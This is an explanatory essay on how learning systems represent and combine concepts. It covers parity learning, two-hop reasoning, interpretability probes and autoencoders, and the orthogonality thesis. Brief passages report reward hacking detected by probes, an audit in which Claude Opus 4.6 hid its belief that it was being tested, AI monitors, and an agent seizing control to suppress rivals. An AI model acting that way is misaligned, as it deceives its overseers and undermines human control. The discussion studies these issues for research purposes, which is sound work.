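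Researchers usually use 3-SAT to study whether it is possible to prove that finding an outcome must take a lot of computation when checking one takes little. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each about three features, such as "red or round or not heavy". The task is to find a combination of features that satisfies them all. Checking a combination takes one pass through the list, but with *n* features there are 2^*n* possible combinations.

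The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it is 2 raised to a constant times

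*n* · log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks toward zero, contrary to ETH, but very slowly. Ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.97 for a million features and 0.13 for 2^10,000. The algorithm doesn't save any computation in practice yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

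The refutation matters more for theory. Many proofs that a problem is hard assumed ETH or its stronger version, which has also been refuted. Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true, but those proofs no longer support them. The algorithm gives nothing new for some other problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^*n* steps.

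P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution, remains open. If the answer were yes, and the algorithm were practical, finding an outcome would never take vastly more computation than checking one, and a system could find the all-zeros file. Goals that take 10^30 bits to state would still require as many resources as before, and a goal about isotopes would still gain 0 bits.

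Particular cryptographic problems can also become easier without any general breakthrough. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms but said the US government's new post-quantum standards were unaffected. One of those standards builds digital signatures from hash functions and allows SHA-512, so the weaknesses probably aren't in SHA-512.

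### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is a good test of learning because it is easy to state. Suppose a learner sees random descriptions made up of *d* yes-or-no features. Each description has a label that gives whether the number of yeses in the same hidden subset of features is odd or even. The learner has to work out which of the 2^*d* possible subsets determines the labels.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. That direction is the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that for parity it contains almost no information about the hidden subset. If the subset is random, the variance of the gradient from one possible subset to another is at most

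G² ÷ 2^*d*

where G² limits the average squared sensitivity of the network's output to its parameters. The result requires uniformly random inputs, a differentiable network, and either squared error or a classification loss whose slope never exceeds 1. It holds for any architecture. With *d* = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset typically has a size of at most G/32,768, so a little noise or rounding can hide it.

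The reason is that different parities are uncorrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a single bounded measurement, averaged over the data, can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. The squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so when *d* = 30, at most 10,000 of the about one billion parities can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with it.

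Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks that were wide enough to express every parity of their inputs. Accuracy fell as the number of input features rose, and at around 30 the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

This theorem assumes a random subset, so it doesn't explain why networks also struggle with one particular parity, such as that of all the features. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a result for any large enough fixed subset S. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It starts from random Gaussian weights, and Gaussian noise perturbs each step of gradient descent. Unless the number of steps is exponential in the size of S, the correlation between the network's output and the right answer almost certainly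 stays below e^(−|S|/18).

With noise of variance 1, a million steps and the narrowest network that the paper shows to be sufficient, the theorem applies only if S has more than about 2,200 features. It therefore confirms the trend but cannot explain failures at 30 features.

Neither result shows that parity is hard to learn in general. Suppose an agent knows that a score for the stones on the tray gives the parity of some subset of their four features, but not which subset. If a red, round, rough, light stone has an even score, then either colour and shape both count or neither does. This is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Four such equations determine the subset, as long as none follows from the others. They can be solved by Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations. With 30 features, about 32 random examples are enough on average. *Poly-time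 universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even a neural network can learn parities in polynomial time, if it is trained by gradient descent on small batches of examples from a carefully designed starting point.

Elimination works only if the labels are accurate. If a fraction of them are wrong at random, the equations contradict one another, and the fastest method that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes takes more than polynomial time.

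When the hidden subset contains only *k* of the *d* features, there are fewer possible subsets, but their number still rises steeply with *k*. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, compared what a two-layer network needs to express such a parity with what it needs to discover it through noisy gradients. Once the subset is known, a width proportional to *k* is enough to express the parity, whatever *d* is. To discover it at a fixed gradient precision, the network needs units whose initial diversity grows roughly as *d*^(*k*−1). Doubling the number of features therefore quadruples the diversity needed for a parity of three and multiplies it by 16 for a parity of five. More precise gradients, for example from averaging over more data, reduce the diversity needed. The bound assumes that the learner leaves its first layer unchanged when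 every gradient it receives is zero.

### When a cost acts as a limit

None of these difficulties is a hard limit as defined earlier, because enough extra computation would overcome it. But a real system has limited computation, so any of them can become a limit in practice.

One kind of budget is a fixed number of layers. Suppose an agent can only check for particular combinations, such as "red and square and rough and light", and answer yes if it finds any of them. To tell whether an object has an odd number of four properties, it needs eight combinations. Each must mention all four properties, because changing an unmentioned property would make an odd total even without changing the agent's answer. By the same reasoning, the agent needs 524,288 combinations for 20 properties, while an agent that can chain its operations needs 19 exclusive-ors.

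How severe this is depends on what each layer can do. If *c* is the number of properties that a stone has, a network with one hidden layer can calculate

*c* − 2·max(0, *c* − 1) + 2·max(0, *c* − 2) − 2·max(0, *c* − 3)

As *c* goes from 0 to 4, the result is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, as required. A single layer is enough because its units can add, and Shoshani and Shamir give a similar construction for any parity. If a rule does need more steps than a network has layers, the network can only approximate it, unless it can run several times and keep its intermediate results, as language models do when they write out their reasoning.

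A deadline has a similar effect, and its severity depends on the goal. An agent with time for only two exclusive-ors per stone can work out the parity of red, round and smooth. This gives no information about the parity of all four properties, so the agent gains 0 bits instead of 1. If the goal is instead a stone with all four properties, a random pick succeeds one time in 16, so an agent can gain at most 4 bits. An agent with time to check only three properties still succeeds half the time and gains 3 bits.

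The same all-or-nothing structure can stop a learner that improves its rule by small steps. On the tray, the rules "red", "red or round but not both", and the exclusive-or of red, round and smooth each agree with the odd-number goal on exactly half of the stones, while the full rule agrees on all of them. A learner that adds one feature at a time and keeps only what improves its accuracy never gets past the first step. If it tries whole rules at random, finding the right subset of 20 features takes about 524,000 trials on average, as with the 20-switch lock. Gaussian elimination avoids this plateau in accuracy using the same examples, so the plateau comes from the learning method.

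### Storing a combination as a new feature

A combination takes fewer operations to express if a system stores it as a feature. If the agent at the tray has a feature for an odd total, the goal of a smooth stone with an odd total takes one further operation instead of four. The odd-number reward also now lies in the span of the linear learner's features, so a least-squares fit finds it at once and the agent gains the full bit.

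Stored combinations also make later learning faster. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that learning a parity of *k* features out of *d* takes on the order of *d*^*k* averaged queries, the kind that gradient descent makes. Revealing one intermediate result can turn a parity of three into a parity of two, which with 100 features reduces the number of queries from about a million to about 10,000.

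Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed a similar effect with images. Each example was a set of *k* small pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. A network that received only the final label learned the task for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When training also rewarded the network for getting each slope right, 2,500 steps were enough for a good solution. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind most language models, can learn parity in even a single gradient update if training scores every intermediate parity and supplies the correct earlier steps. In both cases someone had to provide the intermediate labels, so part of the improvement came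 from extra feedback.

A system can also store combinations it discovers for itself. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* describes a learner that builds programs in combinatory logic and keeps useful fragments as new building blocks. It starts with terms that count an object's spots, stripes and segments, along with addition, subtraction, multiplication and the numbers from 0 to 3. If it learned that a quantity equals stripes times segments, it could store that product and then express "stripes times segments, minus spots" in one more step.

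Each stored feature also adds to the combinations the learner could try next, and extra features can make a fit worse, as Tu and colleagues found with their larger HILP models. A stored combination is therefore worth keeping only if later goals use it. For example, with 20 features, there are 15,504 possible parities of five. An agent that has already stored the right parity of four has to try only 16 candidates for the fifth feature. Storing a parity that shares no features with the new goal doesn't shorten the search, and it adds one more feature to rule out.

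## What do language models show about missing and composite concepts?

Nobody has a complete table of what a language model senses and stores, as we do for the agent at the tray of 64 stones. When a model fails at a goal, researchers therefore have to find out whether it lacks the relevant information, has it at the wrong level of detail, or has the parts but doesn't combine them. Failures to combine are the easiest to isolate, because researchers can check that a model has each part before asking it to combine them.

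### Two facts, one answer

Researchers call "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" a two-hop question because answering it involves combining two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. A correct answer is weak evidence that a model combined them, since it may have read a sentence that connects the song with Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models about invented people. Each of 693 items consisted of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For 450 items, the training data included both the separate facts and the answers to the two-hop questions, which gave the models many examples of combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the models were tested on the two-hop questions.

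The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the separate facts. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In that case, the two open models gave the right city about the same probability as a city from a randomly chosen item.

One possible explanation is the order in which a model stores its facts. Information passes through a model's layers in a fixed sequence, so a model cannot look up the spouse first if that fact is stored in a later layer than the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. The researchers also forced Llama to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second, and it still failed. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse did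 not help either. The layer learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

However, Llama answered some questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also answered some correctly when one fact was invented and the other came from its original training. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could often name Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama got the invented fact right over 99% of the time, the real one about 65% of the time, and the combined question about 20% of the time when it answered without writing out its reasoning. A model that answered the combined question correctly whenever it had both facts right would have scored around 64%, so Llama missed roughly two-thirds of the questions it had the facts to answer.

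### What written steps change

A model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential operations before producing its next word. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal that, without written steps, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including majority-vote gates. Parity is in this class, but some problems that need a long chain of dependent steps appear not to be.

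Each word a model writes is added to its input and gives it another pass through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this lets a transformer solve a larger class of problems. Written steps therefore relax the depth limit, but they add no information about the world.

The two-hop failures had a different cause. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and its success with half-invented facts shows that two lookups can fit in them. Balesni and colleagues speculate that the internal activity that makes a model output the name "Lennon" may not be the activity it needs to look up a fact about Lennon. Once the model has written the name, it reads the name back as an ordinary input, which would explain why writing helped even though the models had enough layers for both lookups.

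Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The two-hop results are still good evidence that a model can have both parts of an answer and fail to combine them, but they are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model can combine.

### Learning to combine skills

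In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering or filtering the characters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. In a second stage, the model practised on some of the functions, and they rewarded it only for correct final answers. They then tested it on combinations of the other functions.

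After training on single functions, the model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If chaining functions had added no difficulty, it would have got two in a row right about 81% of the time and three about 73%. It actually scored below 25% on two and close to zero on three. After training on pairs, it scored 64% on pairs, about 30% on chains of three and 15% on chains of four, although it had never been trained on chains longer than two.

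The type of training also mattered. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs, it scored 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. Reinforcement learning on strings even helped with a different task, the number puzzle Countdown, but only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. It then reached 35% on three-step problems.

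*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with data structures, such as lists and search trees. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations, such as inserting an item, and another on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and usually on single operations too, but training on single operations did little for sequences. The gap was widest when a model had to work out several branches separately and then merge the results. All versions handled the single steps of that task almost perfectly, but as the problems grew, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps fell to nearly zero. The model trained on whole problems did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

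Similarly, in mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but did not reliably improve on problems that needed both.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had to solve several algebra problems in a row, using each result in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved performance greatly if earlier training had included chains of two. Without those examples, performance did not improve, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

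Part of the conflict may come from the difficulty of the practice problems. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that succeed, so it has nothing to strengthen if a model never completes a chain of three. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. Their model had also been pretrained on an enormous amount of text, which could have included nested functions.

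*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* removes that uncertainty by using a model whose earlier training data is fully known. The model first learned from chains of simple symbol replacements. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve new problems that the earlier version rarely solved even with many more attempts. This result counts against the view that reinforcement learning merely makes existing solutions more frequent. But it doesn't show that the ability to combine steps can arise from nothing, since the model had already learned from chains.

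### New words for concepts

Another way to study a model's concepts is to give it a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A model represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that enters the first layer. The researchers put a new word into requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer" and trained only its embedding until the answers resembled 2,100 examples with some trait, such as brevity or flattery.

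They then asked the model what the new word meant and replaced the word with the model's description or a one-word synonym. The table shows how far each moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) towards that of the examples (100%).

| Trait | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
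| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

For most of these traits, the new words probably pointed to concepts the model already had rather than adding new ones. The network is frozen, so a new word can only elicit behaviour that the network could already produce from some input. In this respect, training the embedding is like searching for a better task vector while keeping a reinforcement learner's policies fixed. Plain English descriptions also worked nearly as well as the new words on average, so the model already had a way to represent most of the traits.

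The two exceptions in the table are long answers and the frequent use of "like". For long answers, the word and the description fell short by about the same amount. The examples averaged about 1,500 words, roughly twice the model's usual length, and probably no request could easily get the frozen model to write that much. For "like", the word worked perfectly and the description poorly, so the embedding specified something that the model failed to put into words.

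An embedding can also hold some new information, such as a mixture of traits that no existing word names, because training fits all its numbers to the examples. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable, together with words for short and for numerical answers. They could then ask for different subsets of the three traits. Examples in the prompt generally failed to convey the Gemini trait. On the tray, a new word could stand for "an odd number of the four properties" if the agent already had the machinery to compute it, but no new word could make the agent distinguish isotopes.

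The experiment also found a mismatch between the model's concepts and people's. When asked for synonyms of the new word, which meant one-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack", a word that someone searching for a model's concept of brevity would be unlikely to try. When the researchers asked the original model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

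### Why a model's features may have no single correct list

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for concepts without naming them first. The autoencoder approximates a model's activity at one layer, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the space of possible activity. Training rewards the autoencoder for accuracy and penalises it for using many entries at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to identify what those texts have in common.

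What researchers find depends on their settings, as Williams and colleagues pointed out. One of these settings is the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Some entries in a larger dictionary are new. For example, the 1,536-entry GPT-2 dictionary has an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-entry dictionary has nothing similar. Other entries are finer versions of those in a smaller dictionary. In earlier work on another model, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text.

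Dictionary entries can also merge. Suppose an autoencoder describes the tray agent's four stored properties. With eight entries, one for each value, it uses four entries to describe each stone. With 16 entries, one for each combination of values, it uses only one. The penalty favours the larger dictionary, but both dictionaries describe the same distinctions, and the agent's ontology is the same in both cases.

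To test whether such merging happens in real models, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an entry's parts and had it pick the entry from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the entries.

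Many dictionaries can therefore describe the same activity well. Which one is best depends on how much a researcher values accuracy, using few entries at a time, and keeping the dictionary small. A larger dictionary may have an entry for a chemical element that a smaller one lacks, even though both describe the same network. A coarse dictionary resembles a coarse state abstraction, except that the network may still make the distinctions that the dictionary omits.

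Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks a natural list exists after all, and the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* identifies it as the network's own neurons. Many researchers abandoned neurons because some seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were interpretable, but 99–100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

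The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers would have a good reason to prefer one list, but a goal could still correspond to a long combination of neurons. Even a good list would not fully explain a network. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that the connections between a perfect set of features could still be misleading, because features that never occur together can have a strong connection that does nothing useful.

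### Testing for a particular concept

Researchers can study one goal without a complete list of the system's features. They often start with a probe, a small model trained to predict from the system's internal activity whether a state meets the goal. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activity, while a nonlinear probe can combine the activity in more complicated ways. Researchers can also train the system itself with a score, then remove the score and test what the system can do.

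The table shows what these tests would find for the tray agent's stored features, assuming that training with a score can teach the agent to combine those features but not add new ones.

| Goal | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Agent's gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotope A | no information | no information | 0 of 1 bit |
| Weight grade 3 | probability 1/2 if heavy, 0 if light | the same | 1 of 2 bits |
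| Odd number of properties | no information | exact answer | 1 of 1 bit |

A failed linear probe, like a failed least-squares fit, does not prove that a concept is absent. The probe may also have been applied in the wrong place. The agent's scale registers all four weight grades, and a suitable probe on its reading would identify grade 3 exactly. In a language model, the equivalent mistake is to probe a layer where the information has not yet formed or is no longer present.

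Accuracy can also hide partial information. A probe that never predicts grade 3 is right for 48 of the 64 stones, or 75%. A probe that predicts grade 3 for every heavy stone is also right for 48. The weight feature therefore appears useless when judged by accuracy, although it gives the agent one bit of gain. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the probabilities a probe assigns.

A nonlinear probe finds the odd-number goal, but the agent may never have computed it, because the probe can do the exclusive-ors itself. The agent has only 16 descriptions of stones, so a probe with 16 adjustable numbers could memorize any goal about them. The probe's success shows only that the information needed to compute the goal is present. A researcher can learn more by keeping the probe small, testing it on descriptions it has not seen, and training the same probe on the system's raw input. If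 the probe does equally well on the raw input, the system's processing has not made the goal easier for it to find. Failure is also inconclusive, since a probe trained by gradient descent may miss a parity of 30 features even when all of them are present.

Even a successful linear probe needs a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. An untrained network still passes on information from its input, so the probe may be detecting something real. But if the probe does as well on an untrained copy of the model, its success isn't evidence that the model learned the concept.

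A probe also cannot show that a system uses what it represents. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often identified the intermediate person in a two-hop question but later layers did not use that information. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, may be another example. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies the behaviour and that probes can detect. If the signal represents cheating, a missing concept of cheating does not explain why these models cheat.

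To test whether a system uses a feature, researchers change the feature and check whether behaviour changes as expected. A positive result shows that the feature affects behaviour, but not what it represents. On the second tray, where most red stones were radioactive, a probe for radioactivity would find the colour feature and be right 75% of the time. Changing that feature would also change which stone a red-seeking agent picks. The agent would pass both the probe and the intervention test without any concept of radioactivity, and only a test with blue radioactive stones and red harmless ones would reveal the mistake. If an intervention doesn't change behaviour, it may have been too small, or the system may have a second copy of the information.

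Training with a score tests what a system can learn to do. If the system succeeds only while the score is available, it may just be searching for outputs that score well. If it still succeeds on new cases afterwards, it has either learned to make the relevant distinction or found a stand-in that works on those cases. This doesn't show whether it had the concept before training. Freezing the model and training only a new word, as Hewitt and colleagues did, gives better evidence that the concept was already there. A model may also fail because of how it was trained, not because it lacks the relevant features. For example, a model that never completes a chain never earns a reward.

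### How complete is inspection now?

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that the team now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier move by the Google DeepMind team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. So nobody has a complete list of the strongest models' concepts in which to look up a goal.

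Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out particular concepts a model is using. It reveals intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they describe the work as preliminary.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses text in place of a dictionary. One copy of a language model turns internal activity into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

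Nothing in the training requires the explanations to be true or even readable. Two copies of a model could in principle come to use a word like "lack" in a sense no human reader would guess, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Researchers can follow up with an intervention when such a tool finds a concept, but the tool may also miss concepts that are there.

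## Can a system be equally powerful at every goal?

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The agent at the tray, which finds red stones with ease but can do nothing about isotopes, is not a counterexample, because the thesis is about which agents are possible. It implies that some agent could be good at finding radioactive stones, and one with a Geiger counter would be. It doesn't imply that every agent could be, or that an agent trained for one goal can take up another without difficulty.

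### Versions of the thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible agent. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent agent might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple agent may lack the memory to hold a complex goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible but hard to build.

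The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but Bostrom does not rely on that view. Even if some moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, an agent could want something else more. It could also be excellent at planning without understanding those facts.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or five years to check. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other final goal, "as long as these goals are of feasible complexity".

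Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must name a goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could have, whether it was produced by training, evolution or engineering. To support the thesis, he imagines an agent like AIXI, with practically unlimited computing power, that designs the best real-world agent for a given goal. It would find the best agent possible in our world, but that agent might be much less capable than the best agent for some other goal. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show that a highly intelligent agent is possible for both goals.

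Arbital describes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent is as tractable as its goal, so it need not be complicated, inefficient or defective. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent had to be unable to notice how pointless paperclips are in order to keep wanting them, while an agent that made them for pay could notice this and still make them.

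A goal's tractability here depends only on how hard it is to find actions in the outside world that would achieve it. On Arbital's account, if some goals were especially hard for an agent to keep or to pass on to a successor, that would count against the thesis.

### Goals and training methods

A particular kind of learner can be much better at pursuing some goals than others even if the orthogonality thesis is true. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Jessica Taylor gives the example of reinforcement learners that play Minecraft. Rewarding them only for beating the game fails in practice, probably because they almost never get that far. Agents rewarded for exploring and gathering resources are much more likely to win, although these are not what the designers ultimately want.

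For this kind of learner, the choice of goal affects how capable the agent becomes. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because an agent of another design might be able to pursue the bare goal effectively.

### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor's main criticism, the obliqueness thesis, is that an agent does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. In Taylor's view, greater intelligence also changes values, though it does not necessarily lead all agents to the same ones.

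One argument is that an agent's utility function is defined in some ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, so their goals will tend to differ from those of less intelligent agents. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate a goal from one ontology to another, and doesn't think de Blanc's procedure is satisfactory.

The best reply is that an agent that makes paperclips for pay would also have to work out what counts as a paperclip if physics turned out to be stranger than the agent thought. The translation is therefore part of the difficulty of the goal itself, which the strong form already allows for.

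This reply works when the goal has a definite translation that is just hard to find. If the goal has become ambiguous, the paid agent can ask its employer what to do, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask. That agent can still pick an interpretation and pursue it efficiently, so it loses no capability, but its new goal may not be the one its designers intended. Ontology change is therefore a better argument against goals being stable than against capable agents having them.

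Taylor also argues that values are shorter to describe if they reuse machinery that a mind already has, such as a stored feature for an odd number of properties. Some pairs of minds and goals are therefore simpler than others.

This matters more for which goals are likely than for which are possible. Suppose that reusing a routine shortens an agent's description by 10 bits. If a random process generates programs and each extra bit halves a program's probability, the shorter version is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to turn up. But a 10-bit difference has almost no effect on how well an agent with billions of bits performs. This is a reason to expect some goals more often than others, but not to think that agents with the other goals would be less capable.

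Taylor also points out that a difference in values can offset a difference in beliefs. Suppose one agent gives rain twice the odds that another does, but cares half as much about everything that happens if it rains. The two agents will always make the same choices, so nobody could tell from their behaviour alone which part was belief and which was value. This is a problem if you want to infer an agent's values from its behaviour and keep them fixed while its beliefs improve. The ambiguity does not limit what the agent can achieve, since both descriptions predict the same actions.

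### Goals too large for the mind

Some critics think a simpler observation refutes the thesis, namely that an agent can't want something it has no concept of. A worm with 302 neurons can want to avoid extreme heat, but it can't want a good job, because it has no concept of a job. The same limit applies to the most capable agents. Any agent smaller than the world must compress its description of the world, so some concepts will always be too large for it.

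The worm is a counterexample to the claim that every level of intelligence can be combined with every goal. Bostrom's point about memory already allows for this exception, and the worm doesn't contradict Armstrong's thesis, which is only about highly intelligent agents. A simple agent can sometimes pursue a complex goal through a pointer, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", if something else can read the message inside and score the results.

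The point about very large concepts is harder to dismiss. A typical goal over even 100 features is far too long to write down, so restricting the thesis to goals of feasible complexity excludes nearly all mathematically possible goals. "Almost any goal" is plausible only if it means almost any goal with a reasonably short description, which still includes making paperclips or diamonds and any other goal people can explain to one another.

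### The argument from selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence doesn't guarantee human morality. It disputes that training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce such an agent. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that agents that value intelligence itself will tend to win. On this view, a paperclip maximizer has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent whenever its ontology changes, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Both take resources that its rivals can use to grow.

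The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer would also do research and acquire resources, because these lead to more paperclips later. The essay answers that such an agent may behave well in the short run, but selection also depends on whether its motives hold up over a long period of reflection and competition.

Whether the thesis holds then depends on how large the handicap is. In comments on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis should count as true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had expected a stricter standard, with efficiency approaching 100% as agents become more sophisticated. He also thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high. For example, a goal might have to shape an agent's behaviour at every scale, so that agents with more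 complex goals must do slightly more work.

Even so, Christiano estimated that a 5% handicap would have little effect on a single race between two projects. If each project's productivity typically varies by a factor of two for unrelated reasons, the handicapped project wins about 48% of the time. Christiano noted that the disadvantage grows over a longer period if the random differences average out.

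Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and one doubles its resources 100 times while the other grows 1% more slowly. The slower agent doubles 99 times and ends up with half as much. It would end up with 1/32 as much if it grew 5% more slowly, and 1/1,024 as much if it grew 10% more slowly. Selection could therefore make paperclip maximizers insignificant if their handicap were 10%, but not if it were a small fraction of 1%. The essay gives reasons to expect some handicap but doesn't estimate its size.

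Competition may also end before the handicap matters, because an agent with a trivial goal might gain control early and suppress every rival. The essay treats this possibility as the main crux and responds that staying in control would itself take a great deal of intelligence. That is true, but an agent can use intelligence to protect its paperclips without coming to value intelligence for its own sake.

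Selection may not favour intelligence. One reader pointed out that ants are very successful, and that a world where agents can be copied quickly and with few resources might favour huge numbers of simple ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future.

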